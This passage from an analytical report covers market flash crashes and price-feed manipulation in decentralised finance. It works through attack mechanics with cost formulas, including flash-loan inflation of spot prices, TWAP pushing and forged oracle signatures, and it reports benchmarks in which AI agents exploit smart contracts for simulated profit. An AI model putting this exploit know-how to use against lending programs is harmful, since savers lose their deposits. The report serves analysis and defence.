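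Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Many firms' programs then paused because prices had moved beyond the programs' limits. In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, which market makers had posted to meet a duty to quote at all times. These were at prices such as one cent or $100,000, which the market makers never expected anyone to accept.

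More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchanges and Finra, the industry regulator, cancelled these trades after the market closed but let many other badly priced trades stand. Under the 60% limit, someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 lost $23.

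A trade at one cent in a share with a 1% index weight takes almost 1% off the index until the share trades again. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest but closed only 348 points down. Contracts that settled against closing prices therefore avoided most of the fall. This was lucky timing, since the same crash at 3:58 p.m. would have continued into the close.

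The 2010 findings did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose program had placed large false sell orders in the E-mini that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### Sterling: a low that nobody could agree on

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, investigated the sterling crash with the Bank of England. The times below come from BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) and refer to trading on a Reuters platform for banks.

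| UK time | Dollars per pound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | Traders have exchanged about £252 million in eight seconds |
| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | The CME futures exchange pauses trading for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Several platforms run out of bids |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | Lowest trade on Reuters |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | 1.20 to 1.22 | Partial recovery |
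| About 00:20 | About 2.2% below the starting level | Prices settle |

The market stayed orderly for the first eight seconds, and the gap between bids and offers hardly changed. Much of the later selling was probably mechanical. Dealers with option positions needed to sell more sterling as it fell, and clients had left stop-loss orders. The Bank of England estimated from the records of 12 banks that these two sources could have produced up to £3.5 billion of selling as the price fell from its high to its low. This is an upper limit because some dealers could choose to wait. Total trading on Reuters and the CME over ten minutes was just over £2 billion.

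Nobody has identified the first seller. The fall began ten seconds before 00:07:13, when the *Financial Times* published the Brexit article that early commentary blamed for it. BIS found little if any hard evidence of a mistyped order or an attempt at manipulation, but could not rule out either.

The time of day made the market more fragile. In the days before the crash, when the price moved an extra ten pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent) within a minute, the gap between bids and offers was 2.0 pips wider at night but only 0.3 pips wider during the day. These estimates come from a few days of data and have wide margins of error. Some banks also had less experienced staff on duty at that hour, with lower risk limits.

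Sterling had recovered long before the 4 p.m. fix, and it closed in London only 1.7% down. The harm fell on contracts that depended on the day's low, such as barrier options, which start or end when the exchange rate touches a set level. Suppose a company had bought protection against a fall in sterling that would lapse if the rate touched 1.14. On Reuters prices, the company would still have been protected. But Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* put the low at 1.06 or 1.12, depending on the data provider, and either figure would have ended the protection.

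Currency trading is spread over dozens of platforms, with no central record and no agreed way to determine a low. Dealers told the BIS that they did not feel able to agree on one, for fear of breaking competition or conduct rules. Regulators had fined banks for their chat-room discussions of the fix only two years before. Some pairs of traders cancelled or repriced their trades under their own contracts, so two clients with the same loss could get different outcomes.

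### The VIX: a record without many trades

On the morning of 5 August 2024, after Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12%, the VIX rose 180% to almost 66. It had been that high only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. In the BIS study *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, Todorov and Vilkov (2024) traced much of the rise to how market makers changed their quotes.

To calculate the VIX, Cboe uses the midpoint between each option's bid and offer. Todorov and Vilkov give the example of an option with a bid of 5 cents and an offer of 15, which has a midpoint of 10. If both quotes rise by 5 cents, the midpoint becomes 15. If the bid rises to 10 but a nervous market maker raises the offer to 30, the midpoint becomes 20, although nobody has traded. The VIX is roughly proportional to the square root of a weighted sum of these midpoints, so if every option changed in the same way, it would rise by 22%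 in the first case and 41% in the second. A 180% rise requires the weighted sum to grow almost eightfold.

Bid-offer spreads widened most on the options to which the VIX formula is most sensitive. For some puts that pay only after a large fall in shares, the spread grew from about 25% of the midpoint to more than 80%. Puts with strike prices below the market accounted for about 86% of the spike in the VIX. Trading in S&P options was more than 80 times heavier in regular hours than before the US opening, and on the morning of 5 August the volume in these puts was not much higher than on other mornings. Market makers had already sold over 300,000 more put contracts than they had bought and were reluctant to sell more. Once regular trading began, competing orders narrowed the spreads, and the VIX fell to about 39 by the close.

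The 86% measures how much the puts contributed, not the effect of wider quotes alone. Demand for crash protection had also risen, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. But VIX futures and the volatility implied by other S&P options rose much less, which suggests that a large part of the spike was specific to the formula.

Cboe's head of product innovation, Rob Hocking, defended its method in Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*. He argued that quotes are the next best evidence when there are no trades, because traders have committed to deal at those prices. His colleague John Hiatt said that changing the weights would make the VIX harder to trade. Hocking is right that a buyer of puts that morning faced the higher offer, but neither side has agreed to deal at the midpoint of a very wide quote.

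No VIX futures or options settled at 66, because the settlement auction normally takes place on Wednesday. Under Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025), the exchange now announces the range of strike prices for that auction in advance, so small bids can no longer bring in extra options. The settlement value uses trades where possible, but if an option in the range has no opening trade, which is most likely for the same thinly traded puts, Cboe uses the midpoint of the option's quotes.

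The live VIX can still do harm because banks and funds use it to set risk limits. A fund that sells shares whenever the VIX passes 40 would have sold that morning because of other traders' quotes. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) found in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* that forced selling and higher margin requirements appeared to have amplified the week's volatility. It is unknown how much of this came from the VIX reading.

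### Crypto: collateral priced on one exchange

On 10 October 2025, a US threat of new tariffs on China set off a crash in crypto markets. Exchanges closed a record $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money. On Binance, the largest exchange, many traders had used three tokens as collateral: USDe, which is designed to stay worth $1, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana. Binance valued these tokens largely from trading on its own platform. USDe fell to about 65 cents there while it stayed near $1 elsewhere.

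Suppose a trader deposits 100,000 USDe and borrows $75,000, and the exchange sells the collateral if its value drops below $80,000. If the price of USDe on the exchange falls to 65 cents, the exchange values the deposit at $65,000 and sells it. The trader loses the $25,000 of their own money in the position and still owes $10,000. The sale goes into the same order book that set the 65-cent price, so it lowers the price further and pushes the next borrower's collateral below the limit.

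Arbitrageurs would normally have bought USDe on Binance and sold it elsewhere, but they had trouble moving funds between exchanges that evening, and market makers' programs had withdrawn from the market. According to a summary by MEXC, another exchange, Binance reported that most exchanges had no bids left at times and that high Ethereum fees had delayed arbitrage. CoinGecko explained that accounts with pooled collateral spread the losses, because a loss on one position reduced the backing for all the others.

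Binance denies that its token prices caused the crash. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe mispricing of the tokens after 21:36. Binance later reported that about 75% of liquidations (forced sales) came before the mispricing, according to Cryptonewz (2026). This timing supports Binance's claim that the mispricing did not start the crash, but the figures come from its own records, and about a quarter of the liquidations came during or after the mispricing. Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that offered 12% a year on USDe. Xu has a commercial interest in that explanation, and a promotion could at most explain why so many traders held the token.

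Binance first paid about $283 million to users who had lost collateral because of the mispricing, and later put total compensation at more than $328 million. It also promised $300 million to other traders whose positions had been liquidated and $100 million in loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Binance, a private company, decided who qualified. The crash would not have obliged a smaller exchange to compensate its users, or given it the money to do so.

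### Halts, cancellations and fallback values

A trading halt breaks the selling loop by giving buyers time to return. In 2010 the CME's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the recovery by letting traders enter new orders. The company was praising its own system, but prices did start to recover at that point.

The BIS thought the CME's halts in sterling futures in 2016 might have worsened the pound's fall. Trading in the currency itself continued on platforms that had no such mechanism, but some automated market makers used the futures price to set and hedge their quotes, and the halts left them without it. The BIS could not separate the effect of the first halt from that of the price drop that triggered it.

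A trading halt inside a calculation window causes a different problem. Suppose an oil benchmark is calculated over half an hour. Oil trades at $60 for ten minutes, then crashes to $54 for one minute. In one case, the price recovers at once. In the other, the exchange halts trading for 15 minutes, and trading resumes at $60 for the last four. Traders exchange 1,000 barrels in a normal minute and 5,000 in the crash minute.

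| Calculation method | Benchmark without a halt | Benchmark with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| TWAP, last price carried through the halt | $59.80 | $56.80 |
| TWAP, halted minutes left out | $59.80 | $59.60 |
| VWAP | $59.12 | $58.42 |

With the first method, the halt makes one bad minute count as sixteen. On the 100,000-barrel contract from the earlier example, the buyer owes $320,000 instead of $20,000. Leaving out the halted minutes is much better, but the benchmark then depends on half as much of the window, so a manipulator needs to influence less trading. The halt may still be worthwhile, because without it the price might have fallen further or stayed low for longer.

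Cancelling trades reverses the traders' losses, but the benchmark needs a separate correction. If the exchange in this example cancels the crash trades that evening, the VWAP should go back from $58.42 to $60. The contract's buyer may already have paid $158,000 by then. The administrator has to choose between restating a benchmark that people have already used to settle contracts and leaving a value it knows is wrong.

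Buyers may also stay away because they fear their trades will be cancelled. A trader who buys 1,000 shares at $15 in a crash and sells them on another exchange at $38 makes $23,000. If the first exchange cancels the purchase, the trader still has to deliver the shares and may have to buy them at $40, losing $2,000. After the 2010 crash, CME Group called for uniform cancellation rules, set in advance, and for an end to stub quotes. The Securities and Exchange Commission banned stub quotes later that year.

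A fallback value replaces the benchmark when the normal method fails. If Cboe can't calculate the VIX, it republishes the last value until it can. This works for a brief fault, but the last value may be distorted. Cboe also filters sudden changes in the index. Before the US opening, the filter uses a threshold of half a point and a period of five minutes. Quotes that stay wide for hours, as they did in August 2024, would outlast that period.

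After the crash, Binance switched to valuing wrapped tokens such as WBETH by the amount of the underlying cryptocurrency they convert into (Oramas, 2025, *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*). It also added redemption prices and "soft floors" to its token indices (MEXC, *Binance $283 Million Compensation After USDe, WBETH Depeg*). These changes would have prevented many of the wrongful sales in October. But they would be dangerous if an issuer stopped redeeming its tokens, because Binance would go on lending against collateral that nobody wanted to buy.

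### What automation did, and what AI agents might change

Fixed rules are enough to explain the automated steps in these crashes. In 2010 a program sold in proportion to volume regardless of price, and high-frequency traders made the fall worse without changing their usual behaviour. In 2016 stop-loss orders, some option hedging and many market makers' withdrawals were automatic. Binance's software sold collateral at prices from its own market. The VIX case is less clear, because Todorov and Vilkov explain why market makers widened their quotes but don't examine how far those decisions were automated.

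The role of AI agents in a future crash is conjecture. Tobias Adrian, the International Monetary Fund's departing head of financial markets, warned of herding and flash crashes in an essay covered by *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). Breeden had earlier given a similar warning at the Bank of England. The four episodes allow a rough comparison with language-model agents.

Language models are slow by the standards of these markets. Sterling fell from 1.26 to its low in 38 seconds, so an agent that took ten seconds to read the market and respond could have made only three decisions and would have struggled to drive the fall or stop it. The Binance prices were wrong for about 40 minutes, long enough for more than 200 such decisions. A slow model can also control a fast program. If the model switches off a market-making engine because the news looks alarming, the engine's bids disappear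 at once.

Better judgement should help. A stop-loss order sells a $40 share for one cent because its rule doesn't take account of what the share is worth. A language model could recognise that the price is absurd, or check whether USDe was still near $1 on other exchanges. It could also have noticed that the *Financial Times* article contained no new information, though a less careful model might have sold on the headline. Language models did push prices back towards fair value in the simulated market described earlier, but fair value could be worked out there. In a real crash, an agent can't be sure that the sellers are wrong. Many institutions told BIS that they were content to have stayed out of the sterling market, even though buying at the lows would have been very profitable. An agent told to avoid large losses might well stay out too.

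Similarity between agents is more worrying. In 2016 some firms kept trading throughout, some widened their quotes, and others stopped for two to 30 minutes. This variety left at least a few buyers in the market. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions might all stop at the same moment, though they might also return together and shorten the crash. In Kohli's simulation, giving agents different risk settings halved the severe falls, which suggests that firms could reduce this danger without using different models.

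Agents that share a model provider can also fail together. Binance's database slowed down under the surge in traffic during the crash, and a model provider could slow down too when thousands of agents request decisions at once. Each firm would then need a rule for the orders its agent had left in the market. The obvious rule is to cancel them all, but that would remove the bids just when sellers needed them.

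## How attackers move the price feeds of decentralised finance

Binance is a company, so its managers could decide after the October crash who deserved compensation. In decentralised finance (DeFi), programs on a blockchain do the lending and act on whatever price they receive. Attackers exploit this by distorting the price and borrowing against it before anyone can step in.

### Why a lending program needs an oracle

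A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers, called validators, extend it by approving transactions in batches, or blocks. It can store smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. In a decentralised finance (DeFi) lending program, savers deposit tokens in a shared pool to earn interest. Borrowers can take tokens from the pool after depositing other tokens as collateral.

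The program can't identify borrowers or sue them, so it lends less than their collateral is worth. The collateral factor is the largest loan it allows, as a share of the collateral's value. With a factor of 20%, tokens worth $10,000 support a loan of up to $2,000.

The program applies this rule using a collateral price from an oracle. If the oracle prices the tokens at 100 times their true value, the program treats $10,000 of collateral as $1 million and lends $200,000. The borrower keeps the $200,000 and abandons the collateral, and the savers bear the loss.

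If the collateral is truly worth V, the collateral factor is c and the oracle overstates the price m times,

profit = (c × m × V) − V − cost of moving the price.

If we ignore the last term, walking away from the loan pays whenever m is greater than 1/c. When c is 80%, a price just over 25% too high is enough. When c is 20%, the price has to be more than five times its true value, which makes small distortions unprofitable but not a hundredfold one.

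The collateral is a linked position, like the oil buyer's contract, but the DeFi borrower is paid at once instead of having to wait for a contract to settle. The false price therefore needs to last only until the loan goes through, which can take seconds.

### The cost of moving a pool's price

Many tokens trade against automated pools instead of an order book. Suppose a pool holds x tokens and y dollars. Anyone may swap one for the other, provided that x × y stays the same (ignoring fees). The price of a token is y/x. To multiply that price by m, a trader has to buy tokens until the pool holds √m times as many dollars and 1/√m times as many tokens. This takes

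y(√m − 1) dollars.

The trader gets tokens in return, but pays far more than they are worth. The table shows the result for a pool with $1 million on the dollar side. The last column assumes that other traders notice the high price and sell tokens into the pool until the price returns to normal.

| Price multiplied by | Dollars needed | Trader's loss if others restore the price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $414,000 | $121,000 |
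| 4 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 100 | $9 million | $8.1 million |

In the second row, the trader pays $1 million for half of the pool's tokens, which are really worth $500,000. If nobody else trades, the trader can sell them back to the pool for nearly $1 million. With a typical fee of 0.3% each way, the round trip costs about $6,000.

### Flash loans and averages

An attacker can borrow the $1 million with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels every step of the transaction, so the lender needs no collateral and can lend millions to a stranger.

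Suppose the pool above holds a million tokens at $1 each. An attacker owns another 500,000 and can borrow against them with a collateral factor of 50%. The attacker takes out a $1 million flash loan and uses it to buy tokens from the pool, which raises the pool's price to $4. The lending program then values the attacker's original 500,000 tokens at $2 million and lends $1 million against them. The attacker sells the purchased tokens back to the pool and repays the flash loan. Apart from fees, the attacker ends up with $1 million in exchange for collateral worth $500,000. Other traders have no chance to correct the price, because all of this happens in one transaction.

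The attack works because the oracle uses the pool's spot price, meaning its price at that instant. Any program that calculates a price from its own accounts has a similar weakness. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) describes that July's attack on Summer.fi, which spreads savers' money across other lending programs. One of its funds still counted certain tokens at close to full value after they had lost most of their backing. The attacker had collected these tokens cheaply over three months. Using flash loans of about $66 million, the attacker bought shares in the fund, added the tokens to the fund's holdings to raise the share price, and sold the shares. This and a similar trade against a second fund made the attacker about $6 million in total.

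Averaging a pool's end-of-block prices over several blocks prevents manipulation by flash loan. The attacker has to repay the loan within a single transaction, so the pool's price is back to normal before the block ends, and the average never includes the false price.

An attacker with their own money can still move a TWAP, but it takes a lot of it. Suppose the average covers 150 blocks, about half an hour on the Ethereum blockchain. To double it by controlling the price in one block, the attacker needs that block to show z times the true price, where

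(149 + z)/150 = 2, so z = 151.

If the attacker controls k blocks, the price in each must be 1 + 150/k times the true price. The table applies this formula to the same pool.

| Blocks controlled | Price needed in each | Dollars to reach that price once | Total loss if others restore the price after every block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 times | $11.3 million | $10.4 million |
| 10 | 16 times | $3 million | $22.5 million |
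| 150 | 2 times | $414,000 | $18.2 million |

Doubling the spot price takes $414,000, which the attacker can borrow in a flash loan. Doubling the average costs at least $10 million in any of these three ways, if other traders respond. If nobody does, an attacker with $414,000 can hold the price at double for the full half hour, sell the tokens afterwards and lose little more than the fees. An average therefore does little to protect a token that hardly anyone trades.

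### YieldBlox: an average of one trade

On 22 February 2026 an attacker took about $10.2 million from a lending pool run by the YieldBlox community on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted USTRY, a token backed by US Treasury securities and worth about $1.05. The pool's oracle, Reflector, used the volume-weighted average price of trades on Stellar's exchange over a five-minute window.

The security firm Halborn found that the only market maker in USTRY had withdrawn and that nobody had traded the token in the 15 minutes before the attack. The attacker offered USTRY for sale at an inflated price from one account and used another to buy 0.05 of a token at about $106.70. That trade, worth a little over $5, set the average price.

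A VWAP normally gives such a tiny trade almost no weight. If other people had traded 1,000 tokens at $1.05 in the same window, the attacker's purchase would have raised the average by about half a cent. Because there were no other trades, the attacker's purchase alone determined the average. The trade resembles the self-matches in the language-model experiment by Nandi and colleagues, because the same person was on both sides.

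The pool had a safeguard that was supposed to reject any price that had changed by more than 10%. Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* explains that the safeguard compared each price only with the one from the previous window. The false price lasted for two consecutive updates, so at the second update the change was zero and the price passed the check.

Stellar's main validators then refused to process transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped about $7.3 million. Blockaid praised the response, but it helped to identify those accounts and sells this kind of monitoring. Halborn gives a similar figure for the trapped funds.

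### Mango Markets and Tectonic: collateral that hardly traded

The best-known attack of this kind came in October 2022, against Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large futures bet on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied prices to the oracle, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango accepted the huge paper profit in one account as collateral, and he borrowed about $110 million in other tokens against it. He left the matching loss in the other account. He publicly described his trades as a profitable strategy and later returned about $67 million, but US prosecutors still charged him.

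The attack on 30 August 2026 on Tectonic, the largest lending program on the Cronos blockchain, followed much the same pattern. According to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), the attacker raised the price of Tectonic's own token, TONIC, about 100-fold in 20 minutes and borrowed better-known tokens against it. TRM, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, found that only about $305,000 of TONIC had changed hands in the week before the attack. Users had posted only $26,000 of it as collateral in all of August. Tectonic had nonetheless accepted TONIC as collateral since February 2022, with a collateral factor of 20%.

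TRM used an early estimate that the attacker had borrowed $75 million, 245 times the token's weekly trading. Cronos later put the figure at $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). The higher figure fits better with TRM's finding that deposits in Tectonic fell from about $122 million to $3 million.

The pool formula gives a rough estimate of the push's cost. Halborn put TONIC's liquidity at about $1.34 million. If all of it had been in one pool, with half on the dollar side, raising the price a hundredfold would have taken about $6 million, a twentieth of what the attacker borrowed. The attacker also needed collateral for the $120.4 million loan. At a collateral factor of 20%, that meant tokens with a stated value of $602 million, or about $6 million at the price before the attack. A pool of that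 size could have supplied only a tenth of those tokens, so the attacker had probably built up a holding in advance.

Unlike most victims of such attacks, Cronos could undo transactions. Its validators stopped the whole blockchain and restarted it from the last block before the attack, erasing the 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions that followed. This reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, where Cronos could not reverse it. According to a statement by Cronos Network (2026), the blockchain restarted at 23:49 UTC, about 11 hours after the attack began.

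The rollback also erased every other transaction from those two hours, including payments unrelated to Tectonic. TRM pointed out that Cronos has at most 100 validators, which makes a rollback easier to coordinate. TRM also wrote that Cronos stopped the chain within minutes, but Cronos reported that its team noticed the attack only after about 36 minutes.

An attacker can also invent the collateral. According to TRM, the thieves who took about $285 million from Drift Protocol in April 2026 created a token, put a few thousand dollars into a market for it and traded it with themselves to build up a price history near $1. Drift's oracles accepted that price. But TRM attributes the theft mainly to the attackers tricking people who held approval rights and changing the platform's rules without any waiting period.

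### Bonzo Lend: a false price in a normal market

Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* distinguishes between a manipulated market and a faulty oracle. If someone pushes a $100 token to $200 across the whole market, an oracle that reports $200 has worked correctly. If the market price is still $100 and the oracle reports $70, the oracle has failed. Chainlink sells oracles and benefits from drawing the line there, and savers in a lending pool lose their money either way. The distinction still matters for prevention, because a busier market would have protected YieldBlox and Tectonic but not Bonzo Lend.

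Bonzo Lend is a lending program on the Hedera blockchain. It took the price of a token called SAUCE from an oracle company, Supra, which lets anyone deliver a price update that carries a valid digital signature from Supra's approved signers. On 11 July 2026 (UTC), an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars, and delivered an update that put the price about a trillion times too high. The update's signature was all zeros, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026). Within seconds the attacker borrowed about $9.05 million.

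Supra's checking program should have rejected the signature, but accepted it because the signature and the signer's key were both zero, which made the equation balance. BlockSec stresses that the attacker never touched the market for SAUCE. The attack therefore cost almost nothing, and the formulas for moving a pool's price don't apply to it.

The false price lasted 45 minutes, until a genuine update replaced it. In that time a second person borrowed about $1 million, told Bonzo, and promised to return the money. Supra has since corrected the checking program. QuillAudits reported that Bonzo's foundation would cover users' losses in full, with backing from the Hedera Foundation.

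Bonzo had paid for security reviews of its own contracts, but its bug bounty excluded contracts owned by other companies, according to Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*. Rekt found only one named audit of Supra's oracle, and it covered code for a different blockchain. SAUCE also had no second oracle that might have exposed the error.

An oracle can also give a wrong price without an attacker. In November 2025 a Chainlink feed valued one wrsETH, a token worth roughly one unit of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), at about 1.65 million ETH. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that within 30 seconds someone began borrowing against wrsETH from Moonwell, another lending program. That speed suggests a program was already monitoring for pricing errors, though it would have needed only a fixed rule that compares two prices.

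### How common the attacks are

TRM Labs recorded 32 price-manipulation attacks in 2026 up to the end of August, more than in any earlier full year. Its *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 hacks of all kinds in the first half of the year, up from 83 in the same period of 2025. Price manipulation has also grown as a share of hacks, from one in 17 in 2022 to about one in eight, but its share of the money stolen has stayed flat.

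The count includes only successful attacks that were detected, and TRM doesn't adjust it for the number of lending programs or tokens attackers could target. The count also depends on how TRM classifies each case. For example, TRM's half-year report groups the Drift theft with infrastructure compromises, even though Drift's oracles had accepted a made-up price.

CertiK, a security company, found 344 incidents and $1.31 billion in losses for the same six months, according to defendor's *The Patch Anza Had to Ship Blind* (2026), while TRM's total was $972 million. Some of TRM's loss figures are also out of date. It used the $75 million estimate for Tectonic when it ranked the attack as the third-largest price manipulation on record, after Mango Markets and a 2025 attack on Cetus. On Cronos's figure, Tectonic would be about as large as Mango or larger.

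### How well AI agents exploit contracts

Researchers have used private copies of real blockchains to test whether AI agents can attack smart contracts. Anthropic considers smart contracts a good testing ground because a flaw can allow direct theft, so the damage can be measured in dollars.

In late 2025 a project by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, introduced SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a working exploit. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million, according to CryptoRank.

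The models might have remembered some of these attacks from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. The agents succeeded on 19 of them, CyberInsider reports. This 56% success rate is slightly higher than the rate on the full set, so memory doesn't seem to explain most of the success. On contracts exploited after each model's training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced exploits worth $4.6 million, according to the project summary that Schneier quotes in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*.

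Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited for profit. The researchers also tested the harder task that real attackers face, which is to find flaws without knowing which contracts have them. Agents searched 2,849 new contracts with no known problems and found two flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. With GPT-5, the search cost about $3,476 and the exploits earned a simulated $3,694.

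*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. It scores agents separately on finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all 405 contracts | 51% exploited by at least one of ten models |
| SCONE-bench, 34 contracts exploited after March 2025 | 56% exploited |
| Search of 2,849 new contracts | 2 unknown flaws found |
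| CyberChainBench, exploiting | 43.7% for the best agent |
| CyberChainBench, finding | 37.5% for the best agent |
| CyberChainBench, repairing | 23.4% for the best agent |

The most successful attacker in CyberChainBench, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, made a simulated $57.4 million over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The low repair score worryingly suggests that agents help attackers more than defenders, although a repair also has to leave the rest of the program working. An earlier test, EVMBench, used 120 flaws from professional code reviews. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the original conclusion was that finding flaws limited agents more than fixing or exploiting them did. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current agents would probably score higher.

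The dollar figures are harder to apply to price manipulation. On a private copy of a blockchain, the agent is the only trader. Nobody sells into a false price, no rival program reaches the money first and no validators stop the chain. An attack that holds a price up for half an hour would show a full profit in the simulation, but on a busy live market other traders might turn it into a loss of $10 million or more. This problem doesn't arise for flaws like the one in Supra's checking program, where the attacker needs nothing from the market.

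### Was AI behind any of these attacks?

There is no published evidence that AI planned or carried out the attacks on Mango Markets, YieldBlox, Tectonic, Drift or Summer.fi. TRM has not linked the Tectonic attack to any person or group. TONIC's tiny trading volume and its collateral factor had been public for years, and an attacker could have compared them in a spreadsheet without any unusual ability to read code.

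Bonzo Lend is the only case in which someone directly involved has suggested that AI played a part. Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said the flaw had been publicly visible for two years before anyone found it. He attributed the discovery to a new kind of adversary that "reads every line, every branch, every edge case", as Rekt reports. He offered no evidence, and the explanation suits Supra because it makes the flaw seem hard for people to find. Rekt found no audit of that contract, which suggests a simpler explanation, that few people had looked.

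His theory is still plausible. In May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, a day after its release, to find a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that had existed for more than four years. Hornby reported it so that developers could fix it, according to The Star's *Crypto token's wipeout shows scale of AI-hacking threat* (2026). The case shows that a person working with AI can find an old flaw in live code that other reviewers have missed, although this flaw did not involve an oracle.

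### Moonwell and the missing multiplication

AI may also distort a price feed by introducing errors when it helps to write one. On 15 February 2026, the lending program Moonwell switched on new price-feed settings, including an incorrect one for cbETH, a token that represents ETH deposited to earn rewards. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, or roughly $2,200. The feed should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ETH, but it skipped this step and valued cbETH at $1.12.

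Loans backed by cbETH appeared to have almost no collateral. Automated liquidators, programs that repay bad loans in exchange for the borrower's collateral, began seizing the cbETH in the same block. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, by repaying only about $1,200 of debt at the false price. Other users borrowed cbETH itself against very little collateral. Moonwell's risk managers restricted new borrowing within four minutes, but they couldn't correct the feed without a five-day vote and waiting period, so the liquidations continued.

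Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. About 181 borrowers had net losses of $2.68 million, according to MEXC's summary of Moonwell's recovery plan. Moonwell planned to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest from future income over 12 months.

Accounts differ on whether AI caused the error. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored the faulty code. The record of the code change does list the model as co-author, but the change touched four files, so the model could have co-authored it without writing the wrong setting.

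Moonwell's own report identifies the missing multiplication as the cause. The passages quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* call the error a misconfiguration and don't attribute it to a person or a model. Rekt's *Moonwell* lists the changes credited to Claude, which include removing unused code and improving error handling but not the cbETH setting. The list therefore doesn't support Rekt's conclusion that "the AI made the error". The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

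The evidence therefore shows that Claude worked on the change and did not flag the error, but not that it wrote the faulty setting. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, and the human reviewers also missed the error. Moonwell's token holders approved the change with 99.1% of the votes cast. One edit credited to Claude was a check that a reported price was greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer who examined the code afterwards, pointed out that checking whether the price was sensible would have caught the mistake, whoever had made it.

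## When agents rely on price feeds or help to produce them

The liquidators that took Moonwell's collateral for almost nothing followed their rules but acted on a wrong price. Any agent that trades from a price feed can make the same kind of mistake, and its trades can then spread the error to the market.

Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares worth $100 each, and its rules require it to sell everything after a 5% loss. A fault makes its price feed read $94, so the agent calculates a 6% loss and sells. If every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by 20 cents, the last shares go for $98. The feed may be working again by then, but the price really has fallen to $98, so a second agent with a 2% loss limit sells too. If these sales happen during a benchmark's calculation window, they also lower the benchmark.

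A person might have stopped this at the start, because a 6% fall without any news looks odd and a second screen would have shown that the share still cost $100. But a trader with only one screen, or with strict orders to sell after a 5% loss, would have done the same as the agent.

The effect of a loss limit also depends on whether it sells the agent's shares or only stops the agent from trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a market with 400 agents that copied the decisions of real language models. When agents stopped trading after losing 3%, they no longer deepened price falls that had begun elsewhere. When the limit sold their shares instead, as a stop-loss order does, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

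### Tests with altered prices

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models traded cryptocurrencies on historical prices with four levels of alteration. The score, out of 100, combines the agent's return, its return relative to risk, its share of winning trades and its largest loss. The table shows four of the models.

| Price data | Gemma3-27B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Grok 4.1 Fast |
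|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62.7 | 47.2 | 43.1 | 32.9 |
| Random price errors of about 2%, some false jumps in volume | 34.2 | 46.7 | 42.7 | 33.8 |
| Noise, altered trends and false breakouts | 53.6 | 47.0 | 50.1 | 33.5 |
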